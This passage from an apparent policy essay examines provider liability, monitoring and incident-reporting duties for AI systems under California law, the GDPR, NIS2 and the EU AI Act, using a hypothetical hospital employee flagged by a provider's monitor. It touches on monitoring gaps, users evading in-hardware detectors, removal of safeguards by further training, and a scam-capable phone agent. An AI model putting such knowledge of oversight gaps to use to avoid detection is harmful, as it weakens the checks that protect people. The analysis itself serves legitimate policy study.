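Courts may create a broader duty. In April 2026, people affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada filed wrongful-death and injury lawsuits in California against Sam Altman and OpenAI, which had banned the accused person's account without telling the police. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains that such cases depend on what the provider knew or should have known. Since the 1970s, California has applied a similar idea to therapists, who must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person if a patient seriously threatens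 them. But a therapist knows the patient, while an AI company's reviewer may have only a few pages of text that could be fiction.

Christakis and Swire point out that these lawsuits create a perverse incentive, because the more carefully a provider monitors, the more evidence it creates that it knew of a danger. Meta can't read conversations in its Incognito Chat, which runs in sealed hardware, so a plaintiff would have little knowledge to prove. The detectors inside the hardware can temporarily block a user who keeps trying to get around them, but they don't report the user to Meta.

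Plaintiffs could still argue that Meta should have known its design was unsafe. Christakis and Swire therefore expect accountability to move to the design stage, when the company decides what the system should detect and when it should refuse. That seems fairer than rewarding a company for not looking, but it wouldn't help someone a user is threatening now.

If a strict duty to report penalized companies heavily for staying silent but not for mistaken referrals, they would refer almost every alarming conversation. A referral can seriously harm a person whose guilt is still in dispute, as the Brazilian farmer's 54 days in custody show. A legislature could limit the duty to cases where a human reviewer finds a specific and credible threat, and require companies to publish how many of their referrals the police considered justified.

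### A flagged employee at a hospital

Suppose a hospital in the EU uses a frontier model and keeps the logs in its own cloud account. The provider's automated monitor links 20 requests from one IT employee. Together they look like an attempt to build a tool for copying patient records out of a database. The employee may be stealing data or doing an authorised migration, or a thief may be using the employee's key.

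The hospital has to act first because it decides how its patients' and employees' data are used, which makes it responsible for that data under the GDPR. Its security team should ask whether anyone authorised the work, suspend the key if nobody did, and copy the flagged requests into a case file before the logs expire.

Few people should see the file. The investigators need it, and the hospital's data-protection officer can advise on handling it. The employee's line manager doesn't need it unless the suspicion proves justified. Prompts may contain patients' names, which the hospital should remove before showing the file to anyone outside the investigation. The employee can generally ask for a copy of their own data, although the hospital may withhold parts to protect other people. Police can seek the file through legal process. The provider's staff don't see the requests by default.

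What the hospital and the provider must report depends on what the investigation finds.

| Finding | The hospital | The provider, if it follows the Code |
|---|---|---|
| The work was authorised | Closes the case and deletes the extra copy | Reports nothing |
| An attempted theft failed | Considers discipline and a police report | Usually reports nothing, but may note a near miss |
| Someone copied patient records | Tells the data-protection authority within 72 hours unless harm to patients is unlikely, and warns patients if the risk is high | Reports a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 days of learning that its model was involved |
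| Someone destroyed records that the hospital can't restore, endangering patients | Tells the data-protection authority and patients in the same way | Reports within 2 days if this counts as disruption of critical infrastructure |
| A patient died as a result | Also follows national rules on unexpected deaths | Reports within 10 days |

The hospital probably has a second set of deadlines under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services. That law requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

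Whether the two-day deadline applies depends on how authorities interpret "serious and irreversible". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises draft Commission guidance under which a disruption is serious if it creates an imminent threat to life or physical safety, and can be irreversible if essential data such as patient records are permanently lost. The Commission wrote the guidance for a different part of the AI Act, but the Code uses the same phrase.

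That part is Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems. It wouldn't apply if the employee used an ordinary programming assistant. If the model were part of a system for triaging emergency patients, the system's maker would have to report serious incidents to a national authority, generally within 15 days. RSM, a consulting network, notes that companies in industries with their own reporting rules, such as medical devices, only have to report breaches of fundamental rights under this article. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to start in August 2026, so a hospital has to check which of them already apply.

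The monitor might itself count as high-risk under the Act, which puts AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour in that category. A tool that looks only for stolen keys and cyberattacks probably doesn't qualify, but it could if managers started using its alerts in performance reviews.

The duties conflict most over the 20 requests. The provider's later reports to the AI Office should include the inputs that led to the harm, but only the hospital has them. The hospital hasn't signed the Code, so the Code doesn't oblige it to hand them over, and medical confidentiality may forbid this. The Code allows the provider to record that the information is missing. A better solution would be for the contract to require the hospital to tell the provider promptly about confirmed incidents and to supply the relevant requests without patients' details.

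An American hospital would instead have up to 60 days to notify patients of a breach under federal health-privacy law. The AI provider would probably not have to report the theft to California, because the theft of one hospital's records is far below the state's threshold for catastrophe.

### Local models and missing duties

If the hospital instead runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it keeps all its duties to patients, employees and authorities. But no provider checks the traffic, so the hospital has to supply the detector and notice the 20 requests itself.

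The model's developer may still have duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* explains that open-source models are exempt from some documentation requirements unless they carry systemic risk. The developer of a very capable open-weight model must therefore track serious incidents, even though it can't observe the model's users. It can search malware collections and public forums and invite people to report problems, but it will learn of most incidents late, if at all. Its duty under the Code to protect the model against theft ends when it publishes the weights.

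These duties mostly don't apply to smaller models. Ansari points out that the legal thresholds are based on the computing used to train a model, not to run it. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training text, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 200 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold, far more than developers normally use for a model of that size. GUI-Owl, the phone agent that can run scams, is about this big. The developer of such a model has no duty under Article 55 to track the harm it does unless the Commission designates the model individually.

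People who remove a model's safeguards by training it further usually have no such duty either. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become the provider of a new model only if the extra training takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original.

There is another gap for companies that host other developers' open-weight models. The host receives the prompts and could monitor them, but the duties in Article 55 normally stay with the developer, who doesn't receive the prompts. Legislators could close this gap by requiring anyone who runs a highly capable model for the public to track and report serious incidents. That requirement still wouldn't cover a person who runs a model at home. Using the model to commit fraud would be illegal, but no company would have a duty to detect it.
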